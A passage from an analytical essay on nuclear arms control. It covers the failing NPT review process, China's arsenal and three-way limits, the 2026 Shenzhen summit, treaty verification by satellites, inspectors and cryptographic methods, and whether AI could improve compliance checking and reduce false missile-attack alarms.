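The wider system weakened too. Under the bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states give up nuclear weapons while the five recognised nuclear powers work towards disarmament. Its members hold a review conference roughly every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed final document, the third in a row to fail to produce one, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The NPT remains in force, but if states outside the five conclude that the bargain no longer holds, some may want weapons of their own.

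### China and the problem of three

China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads in January 2025 to 620 a year later. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though most of its warheads remain in storage. If China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will still have only about a quarter of either country's current military stockpile. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that Beijing cites this gap as its reason for staying out of three-way talks. China has instead proposed that nuclear-armed states promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first.

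Limits among three states are also harder to design. If each state wants at least as many weapons as the other two combined, no treaty that leaves any of them armed can satisfy all three. With arsenals of *x*, *y* and *z*, the first state needs *x* ≥ *y* + *z* and the second needs *y* ≥ *x* + *z*. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*z*, so the third state can have no weapons, and the same argument applies to the other two.

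States could avoid this by seeking only enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. But two rivals together can destroy more of those weapons than one can. If each rival has 100 single-warhead missiles, they can aim two warheads at each of a third state's 100 silos and leave it with about four missiles. Twenty missiles on submarines that neither rival could find would survive an attack by one or both. A three-way treaty would therefore be easier to reach if each state relied on hidden forces and cared less about matching its rivals' totals. Governments would have to change how they think about deterrence, which may be harder than agreeing on a number.

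The governments also disagree about who should take part in the talks. The United States wants China included. Russia's presidential spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in November that arms control is first of all a matter for Moscow and Washington, according to RIA Novosti's *Контроль над вооружениями должен обсуждаться Россией и США, заявил Песков* (2026). In October he had said that the two could not ignore British and French weapons, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026).

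### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. In Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the fourth and last point of their joint declaration repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contains no date or limits. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

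There were faint signs that China might be moving toward arms control. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will join arms control, though one omission doesn't prove that Chinese policy has changed. Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. Such a cut would leave about 1,700 in the American military stockpile, still nearly three times China's total. But this is only Trump's account of the offer, and he called such a cut "a hard thing" to do.

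Kimball called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The United States, Russia and China had already endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also had a forum for discussing nuclear risks, the "P5 process", where they have met with Britain and France since 2010 without producing tangible arms control results. Kimball wants all five countries to freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

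The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the summit could become a starting point but saw no basis for saying that talks would begin soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026). Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) adds that he thought it rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing. As of early December, the United States was not negotiating arms control with Russia or China.

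### Failures of politics and failures of technique

Most of these treaties ended for political reasons. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of ratification in the US Senate. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted missile defences, and New START expired during the war in Ukraine and a dispute over including China. Better software for counting missiles would not have changed any of these decisions.

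The INF Treaty ended with the United States accusing Russia of cheating. Washington had detected what it considered a banned Russian missile and had complained about it publicly for about five years, so the treaty's end was less of a technical failure than it looks. Clearer evidence might have made Russia's denials less convincing to other countries, but it would not have given Washington a way to make Moscow give up the missile.

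Judging by their stated reasons, China and Russia would keep refusing treaties even if AI let them detect all cheating. China objects to the difference in arsenal sizes, and Russia objects to which countries take part and how narrow the agenda is. These may not be their real reasons, and Perry World House stresses how uncertain outsiders remain about why China is expanding its forces. If China's real worry is that inspections would expose its missiles to attack, better ways of checking compliance might matter more than its public statements suggest.

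AI could also speed up negotiation. Peskov has warned that arms talks will inevitably take a long time because they are so complex, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Песков* (2026). Language models might draft treaty text, and other software could quickly calculate how many weapons each side would have left after an attack under different limits. This could save months once governments are negotiating seriously, but it gives them little reason to begin.

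The ban on nuclear tests is a more mixed case. The United States alleges that China carried out a test in June 2020 equal to ten tons of conventional explosive, which is tiny for a nuclear weapon. At a United Nations side event in October 2026, a senior American official, Christopher Yeaw, argued that the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot verify the treaty's complete ban on nuclear explosions (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). In May, France, Britain and the United States had proposed talks on ways to detect tests of any size. Software that could better distinguish small explosions from earthquakes and mining blasts might help with this. But diplomats described Yeaw's presentation as confrontational, and senior Chinese officials denied a CNN report that they had proposed mutual visits to weapons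 laboratories. Without such access, governments could still dispute a faint signal, however well software analysed it.

Warheads in storage pose a more purely technical problem. New START did not cover them, and it also left out Russia's roughly 1,800 short-range weapons. A treaty that limited every warhead would need a way to count small objects inside guarded buildings. Satellite photographs do not show what is inside a bunker, so AI could help count the warheads only after a state agreed to admit inspectors or their instruments.

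## Checking compliance: inspectors, satellites and AI

Verification means checking a state's compliance with its commitments well enough to catch a militarily important breach in time to respond. The United States and Russia did this for decades with satellites, inspectors and exchanges of data. AI might make verification cheaper. It might also make verification possible where states refuse to admit inspectors, which could make some agreements acceptable that are now out of reach. Only the second possibility would show that arms control needs AI.

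### What verification has to catch

No verification system catches every violation. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual aim as an acceptable probability of detecting a significant violation. Each government decides for itself what "acceptable" and "significant" mean. What counts as significant also depends on the size of the arsenals. A few hidden warheads hardly matter to a state that faces thousands, but one or two could be decisive if every state had disarmed.

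In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

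### How New START did it

New START combined several kinds of evidence about American and Russian long-range forces. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, describe the main ones:

1. Twice a year, the two sides exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers.
2. In between, each side notified the other of changes, such as a new launcher leaving a factory or a missile moving to another base.
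3. Missiles and bombers carried unique identifiers, which inspectors could compare with the data.
4. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at missile, submarine and bomber bases.

At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and the hosts showed them its front section. This holds the re-entry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. A cover hid the details, so the inspectors counted the bumps in it and compared the total with the number the hosts had declared. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Between visits, each side monitored the other's bases by satellite, and the treaty forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites.

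Inspectors can detect large-scale cheating by checking a small random sample of missiles. Suppose a country secretly adds one warhead to each of 60 of its 400 missiles. Each random inspection has a 15% chance of picking one of those 60, so ten inspections have an 80% chance of finding at least one. If the country cheats on only four missiles, the chance falls to about 10%, but four extra warheads would make little difference to a force of 1,550.

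The system had gaps. After inspectors named a base, the hosts had an hour to lock it down, and Russia could often move its mobile launchers out in that time.

### Why states resist inspections

The information inspectors collect to check compliance can also help an enemy. Precise, current data on missiles, for example, would make them easier to target. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring side would gain more from attacking or building more weapons than from keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

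Their model shows how good monitoring has to be. If one ignores a small discount for delay, a state has no reason to cheat secretly as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose a state gets a benefit of 40 from the agreement (S), which it stands to lose by cheating. Having the forbidden weapons would gain it 100 (G), and making them would cost 4 (k). A secret effort has a 20% chance of producing them within a given period (λ). To deter cheating, the other side's chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded (τ) must then be at least 25%. If the state could cheat twice as fast, with λ at 40%, τ would have to be at least 83%. Satellites and spies might achieve 25% without the state's help, but 83% would probably take inspectors.

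Several historical cases fit the theory. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him. In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides solved this without AI by negotiating a compromise of limited visits and a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile but did not reveal the details of permitted ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), equipment developed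 for the treaty distinguished missile types by the neutrons they emitted.

SALT I is the best precedent for the view that AI could make new agreements possible. If software can raise τ without inspectors, as satellites did, states could agree to limits that they cannot check today. However, Daley warns that better analysis also lets a monitor infer more secrets from the data a state provides. A state that fears this may share less data. The sensors that count its missiles could also help an attacker target them.

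The model also assumes that monitoring may miss cheating but never wrongly flags a state that is complying. Real monitoring does produce false alarms, and AI software that scans thousands of images could produce many of them.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

Russia is unwilling to accept regular inspections, so Morić and Korda designed a system without them. It would keep New START's limits, data exchanges and notifications, but replace on-site inspections with cooperative technical means, meaning remote monitoring that the monitored state assists.

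Counting launchers is the easiest part of checking compliance. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, which is hard to hide. In 2021, private analysts using satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Factories for mobile launchers, submarines and bombers are few and well known, so analysts can use satellites to monitor what comes out of them.

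The host would show whether a silo holds a missile by opening the door as a satellite passed over, at a time the other side chose. The sharpest ordinary commercial images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, meaning each pixel covers a 30-centimetre square on the ground, which may not be enough. In one image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether they were looking at missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites are sharper. A secret photograph that Donald Trump posted on Twitter in 2019 revealed that American satellites could reach a resolution of 10 centimetres or less, which should be enough in good weather. The host could also light the silo, paint the missile's cover a distinctive colour, or put a radar reflector in an empty silo.

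Satellites that pass more often than every 12 hours should catch a state that tries to load a silo secretly. Loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours and requires cranes and special vehicles, which are visible even at a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres.

Bombers move, so the system would track them in two stages. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would photograph the bases, and software would find and count the bombers in the images. When the sky cleared, the system would direct an optical satellite to the same base to read a code painted on each aircraft. Inspectors would look up the code in a shared database to check that the bomber was where it should be. Mobile launchers could also carry codes and come out of their shelters at agreed times.

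Finally, the other side would choose a missile, too late for the hosts to change its load, and the hosts would take off its nose cover so that a satellite could count the re-entry vehicles. A simpler option is to assume a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, much as New START counted every bomber as one warhead.

| Task | What makes it possible | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new silos | Frequent images and large earthworks | Faster searches of large areas |
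| Checking whether a silo is loaded | An open door and very sharp images | Little |
| Catching a secret loading | Images more than twice a day | Automatic alerts |
| Tracking bombers | Radar, painted codes and a shared database | Counting aircraft and directing the optical satellite |
| Counting re-entry vehicles | A missile with its nose cover off | Little |

Morić and Korda describe a specific role for AI in tracking bombers and watching warhead storage sites. The other entries in the last column are reasonable extensions, but most would only save labour. The United States has 450 missile silos, so photographing each one four times a day would produce 1,800 images. If each image took two minutes to analyse, about eight analysts could get through them in a working day, for a total of 60 hours of work.

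### Evidence from monitoring without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union observed the unratified SALT II limits until 1986 without inspectors. Each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to watch for new silos, follow missile tests and count launchers. They also did not hide what the other side needed to see.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In January 2025, the US State Department's arms control bureau still judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring could have detected major violations without Russia's help.

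That is reasonable, but the bureau's finding of no large violation does not show that it would have caught one. American analysts could also compare the new images with years of information from inspections and data exchanges, which is becoming less useful as Russia replaces its missiles. The judgement covered only large-scale activity, so it did not rule out a small excess of warheads.

The longer record is also encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, which include those of the INF Treaty, START I and New START, but all of those systems used inspectors. Some weaker systems failed, most notably international inspections that missed secret nuclear facilities because they concentrated on declared ones. The record can include only cheating that somebody eventually discovered.

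### Proving compliance without a treaty

A state could also prove its restraint without waiting for a treaty. Patton and Podvig, in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 study for UNIDIR, call this demonstrative verification. In their main example, a country promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in its 300 silos, so at least 200 silos should be empty. It then takes these steps:

1. It publishes a list of all 300 silos.
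2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a "hash" of each entry. This is a string of characters computed from the entry. Outsiders cannot work out the entry from the hash, but they would notice if the country changed the entry later, because the hash would no longer match.
3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, selects an entry, and the country reveals which silo it refers to.
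4. A day later, the country opens that silo to satellites or shows it on live video.

Observers may not need to see inside a missile silo to tell whether it is in use. Missiles and warheads need a controlled environment, so a silo left open for a long time is probably empty.

Suppose the country secretly keeps 150 missiles. Then only 150 of the 200 silos it lists as empty are actually empty. Each draw from the list has a 25% chance of picking a false entry, and eight draws over four years have a 90% chance of picking at least one.

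A country that cheated more carefully could list 50 of the empty silos twice. Patton and Podvig would draw two entries each time to discourage this, but with 50 duplicates the chance of drawing a matching pair is only about one in 400. The country might also empty the chosen silo overnight. Patton and Podvig consider a day's notice too short for that, but they estimate that removing the warheads takes several hours and removing the missile several more. The scheme depends on satellites to detect the extra missiles in the first case and the cranes in the second.

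Unlike Morić and Korda's system, this one needs no negotiation, but rivals can more easily dismiss it because the country writes its own rules. The demonstration uses cryptography, a lottery and a camera, and does not require AI.

### What images do not show

Satellite images cannot show whether a re-entry vehicle holds a real warhead or a decoy. They can only set an upper limit on the number of warheads, since a missile with three re-entry vehicles carries at most three.

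Stored weapons are even harder to check because satellites cannot see into bunkers. But satellites can watch the roads outside, and Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains or compacted sand across these roads and putting concrete blocks in front of the bunkers. Analysts can detect small changes in the ground by comparing radar images from successive passes, and AI could alert them to unusual ones. These changes show only that something has moved, and satellites do not yet watch any site continuously, so a state could probably move a few weapons without anyone noticing.

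Better image analysis cannot solve these problems, because the images do not contain the necessary information. AI might be able to estimate how many warheads a bunker holds by combining images with intercepted messages, shipping records and other intelligence. Such estimates might help a government's own planning, but they would be weak proof of cheating, since the accused state could deny them and the accuser would be reluctant to reveal its sources.

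### Checking a warhead without learning its design

An inspector next to a warhead could tell whether it is genuine with a radiation detector. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off neutrons and gamma rays, which the inspector can compare with agreed ranges or with readings from a warhead known to be genuine. But detailed readings would also reveal how the warhead works. Widening the agreed ranges gives away less of the design but makes it easier for a fake to pass.

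One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the readings and shows the inspector only "match" or "no match". The inspectors have to trust that the hosts have not rigged the device, and the hosts have to trust that it is not leaking secrets. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed such a system for plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues report that the work ended after political support faded, leaving questions about how to authenticate the equipment unresolved.

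A zero-knowledge protocol avoids much of this problem. It proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 30, 70 and 50 counts to three detectors. Before the test, the hosts secretly load the detectors with 70, 30 and 50 counts, so that a genuine warhead brings each to 100. The inspectors see only the three totals, which would be 100 for a genuine warhead of any design. A fake that adds 30, 40 and 50 would leave one detector at 70.

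The hosts could try to load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, they have to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the object being tested and which to use on a warhead they already trust. A set adjusted for the fake would give the wrong totals on the trusted warhead. Hosts who cheat have at best a 50% chance of passing one test and about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

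No treaty has used such a check yet. Mayhew and colleagues call the approach promising but warn that it is complicated and that negotiators don't know it well. It also requires a state to let inspectors near its warheads. None of these methods needs AI. Putting a neural network inside an information barrier could make verification worse, because both sides would find the network harder to check than a simple program.

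### How well AI performs

Few published studies measure how well AI does these jobs under realistic conditions. One of the closest, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), describes neural networks that search satellite images for Chinese air-defence sites. The researchers trained their main detector on 101 sites in China, then tested it on a separate region in the south-east with 16 known sites. Other detectors looked for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles to help confirm suspected sites.

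Sixteen sites are too few to establish a reliable error rate. Even if a detector found all 16, its true miss rate could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sites were also fixed and already known to analysts. A mobile nuclear missile under a roof or a net would be much harder to find.

*Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) cites several studies that show the potential of machine learning for monitoring civilian nuclear sites. Glaser and Niemeyer expect software to flag changes at a facility and analysts to check them. This division of labour is sensible, but showing potential in a study doesn't establish how often the software would make errors in routine use.

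The network that monitors for nuclear tests has about 300 sensor stations. Developers can train software on huge numbers of recorded earthquakes and mining blasts, but there are very few recordings of tiny nuclear explosions, and even fewer of nuclear explosions in large underground cavities, which muffle the signal. This makes it hard to measure how often the software would miss a test that a state had tried to hide.

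Training images are scarce because there are few nuclear missile bases in the world. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes making artificial images for a verification exercise. Artificial images could also help train detectors, although a program that does well on them may do worse on real ones. The same techniques could be used to fake evidence of a violation or of compliance.

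Decoys also make compliance harder to check. A cheater could put an inflatable missile or a cover inside a silo, and could design it to fool the detector if they knew how the detector worked. Painted codes and random selection are probably a better defence than more advanced software, because the cheater would have to keep many false details consistent for years.

### Whether AI is needed

The case for AI is strongest when the search covers a whole country. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, and one leading commercial satellite photographs a strip 13 kilometres wide. Covering the country once would take about 56,000 images, each 13 kilometres by 13. At ten minutes per image, checking them all in a day would take nearly 1,200 analysts. If software could rule out 99% of the images, a dozen analysts could check the rest. Glaser and Niemeyer argue that people looking at single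 images can no longer keep up with the number satellites produce, and they are clearly right about daily searches on this scale.

Verification rarely requires a daily search of a whole country. Silos take months to build, so a monthly search would be enough, and about 60 analysts could do that without AI. A daily search would matter mainly for finding hidden mobile missiles. A state that could reliably find them could also attack them, so its rival would have good reason to make the search harder. Painted codes and scheduled displays let a state show how many launchers it has without revealing where they patrol.

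After deep cuts, even small violations would matter, and the main worry would be a few warheads hidden indoors. Satellite images are of little use for finding these, so AI might not be any more useful than it was before the cuts.

Better detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In the earlier example, monitoring had to catch a slow cheater at least 25% of the time. If the other side responds to only half of the violations it detects, that requirement rises to 50%. Software could help reach 50%, but a government that responded more reliably could bring the requirement back towards 25%.

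AI can save labour in checking limits on missiles, launchers and bombers, which is especially useful to international bodies and smaller states that cannot afford large teams of analysts. It would be necessary only if states were willing to limit something that software could monitor but people, satellites and cooperative displays could not. Hidden mobile missiles are the most plausible candidate, but no published test shows that AI can find them reliably enough to support a treaty.

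## False alarms: better warning or more time to decide

Analysts checking compliance with a treaty can spend weeks on a suspicious image, but officers who see signs of a missile attack have only minutes to assess them. AI might make their warnings more accurate, but governments could also change their launch policies so that no leader has to act on a warning before knowing whether it is true.

### How much time leaders have

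A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, compared with about 30 for one fired from Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). To launch American silo missiles before the attack destroys them, everyone from the sensor operators to the launch crews must finish their work within that time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that the launch itself takes two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for missiles on submarines. Even with 30 minutes of flight time, that leaves at most 28 minutes for everything else before a silo launch and 18 before a submarine launch, though submarines hidden at sea can launch later.

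The president would get only a small part of this time. The Congressional Research Service's updated *Defense Primer* (2024) reports an estimate of less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. A Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline leaves two or three minutes at most for weighing the options. An attack from nearby submarines could leave even less. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US Senators Hart and Goldwater warned that such an attack could also destroy many of the radars and command posts the president would depend on.

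### Four false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. A test scenario, usually described as a training tape, had entered the live computer system at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs missile warning. In a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers noticed within a minute that the warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches. Radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Officers judged the warning false in under six minutes, or eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

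By then at least ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, reports that missile crews had gone on higher alert and bomber crews had gone to their planes.

Officers exposed the imitation by comparing the display with the raw sensor data. It was so realistic that better pattern recognition would not have exposed it. NORAD later got a separate $16 million test facility so that nobody would have to run tests on the live system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes this and other repairs.

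The next serious alarm came at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip had begun turning some of the zeros into 2s.

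The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and they differed between command posts. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile's flight, according to the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Nine minutes after NORAD judged the data false, a Pentagon officer called a higher-level conference, which led a command plane in the Pacific to take off. The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

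Pattern recognition would have added little here either, since the sensors were already correct. A simple check of NORAD's outgoing messages against its own data would have caught the fault, and NORAD introduced one afterwards. It also removed the missile counts from its test messages.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the alarm was. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. The GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the false warnings of this period. During one of them, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting that about 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security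 Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, but the Arms Control Association places it on 3 June 1980, which fits a 3 a.m. call better.

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that received the signals, judged them false because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana probably caused the false alarm, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellites viewed American missile fields at a low angle, which normally reduced such reflections, but that night the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

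Petrov could not launch anything, and several levels of command stood between him and a decision to retaliate. But Forden warns in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Soviet leaders might have launched by mistake if the glare had looked like hundreds of missiles.

Better pattern recognition might have helped most in this case, because a sensor had misread a natural signal. But the system was new, and its designers probably had no recordings of this kind of glare to learn from. The Soviet Union apparently solved the problem the next year with a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle.

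On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a large rocket rise from the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled an American submarine missile that might explode high above Russia to blind its radars before a larger attack. According to the Nuclear Museum, Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, they could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

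President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, rated its danger 3 out of 10 in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). He doubted that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and said that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching. AI might have worked out the rocket's path a little sooner, but the radar had correctly detected a large rocket, and the crews had not received Norway's message.

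### What AI could improve

Early-warning crews constantly deal with ambiguous signals. Sensors have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms in that period went to the next level. They came from the test scenario, the faulty chip, a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and Soviet submarine missiles fired in training.

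Software that combined satellite and radar data could use each to check the other. If a satellite reported 200 launches but no radar detected a missile where one should have been minutes later, the software would lower its estimate of the probability that the attack was real. It could learn to recognise common sources of error, such as glare or falling debris, and detect when one sensor or message disagreed with the rest. Officers and leaders would also have more time to think if the software did this faster than people. Cutting an assessment from six minutes to two would give the president four more minutes, more than the Nuclear Threat Initiative's timeline allows in total for weighing the options. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues for reasons like these that AI could reduce nuclear risk, provided people don't surrender their judgement to it.

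Much of the work of catching false alarms needs only ordinary programming. A simple program can calculate when the sun will line up with a satellite, compare a message with its source, or check a rocket against a list of announced launches. Machine learning is more useful where nobody can write a clear rule, such as for telling a new type of missile from an unusual fire by its heat, but it has few examples of such cases to learn from.

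### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real attack happens once in a million days, and that the system almost never misses one but gives a false alarm once in a thousand days. Over a million days it will give about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real.

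More generally, if *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the chance of detecting it and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, then

chance that an alarm is real = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose AI makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. A million days would bring one false alarm and one real one, so an alarm would be real about half the time. But a second warning system, no better than the original, could achieve the same result without AI. If its errors were independent of the first system's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days (0.001 × 0.001). If leaders believed only alarms raised by both systems, about half of those alarms would be real.

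| Warning system | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary system | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One system with AI that makes false alarms 1,000 times rarer | 1 | 50% |
| Two ordinary systems with independent errors | 1 | 50% |
| Two ordinary systems that share 1% of their errors | 11 | 8% |

These figures are for quiet times. If the chance of an attack rose to one in a thousand per day during a severe crisis, an alarm from the single ordinary system would be real about half the time. With the AI system or two independent systems, an alarm would be real 99.9% of the time. Better warning is therefore especially valuable in a crisis, when leaders have good reason to take an alarm seriously.

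Making false alarms rarer could also make leaders more likely to act on the ones that remain. Suppose an ordinary warning system gives 1,000 false alarms, and leaders have a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching in response to each. The expected number of mistaken launches is 0.1. If an AI system gives one false alarm, but leaders trust it enough to have a 1 in 10 chance of launching, the expected number is still 0.1. AI would lower the risk only if it cut the number of false alarms by a larger factor than it raised the chance of launching in response to each.

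### Why independent sensors are hard to get

The last row of the table shows how much the reliability of a double alarm depends on the two systems failing for different reasons. If 1% of the first system's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second, then over a million days both systems will give false alarms together ten times from a shared cause and once by coincidence. An alarm from both systems would then be real only about 8% of the time.

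American satellites detect a missile's heat and radars detect the missile itself, so glare that causes a false reading on a satellite should not affect a radar. But data from both can pass through the same computers. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors were right and the errors came in afterwards. A rocket with a harmless purpose can also cause a false alarm, since both kinds of sensor would correctly report a rocket.

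Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. Satellites could give the Soviets about 30 minutes' warning, but radars could give at most about 15 because they could not see missiles below the horizon. A leader who insisted on confirmation by radar would lose about half the available time. If a submarine fired a missile from nearby, there might be no time left.

Data from a rival's sensors would be technically independent but hard to trust. In the 1990s the Clinton administration proposed a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share warning data. Forden argues that the centre would not have reassured Russia, because Russia would never expect the United States to report its own attack.

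AI programs have similar problems. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several programs with different training data. This is sensible, but if all the data came from the same simulations or sensors, the programs could still make the same mistakes.

### Obstacles to reliable AI warning

Without recordings of a real nuclear attack, developers would have to train and test AI on missile tests, space launches and simulations. Software that correctly identified 10,000 simulated attacks might still miss a real one that differed from the simulations.

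Testers would also find it very hard to prove that false alarms had become as rare as in the example. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no more than one in a million days, they would need about three million days of data without a false alarm, or more than 8,000 years. Fifty years of data without one would show only that the rate was below about one in 6,000 days. For two ordinary sensors, fifty years would be enough to estimate each one's false-alarm rate, but not to rule out a rare cause that affected both.

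An enemy could also try to disguise a real attack as a known source of error, or insert false data to make operators distrust a real warning. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether American crews could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. Software that rejected more signals as errors would produce fewer false alarms, but could make an attack easier to hide.

Automation bias could lead officers to believe the software even when it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flying task a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to alert them to a problem, they missed it more often than participants without the aid did. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though it contradicted their training and instruments they knew were reliable. The participants were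 students, not missile officers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in officers.

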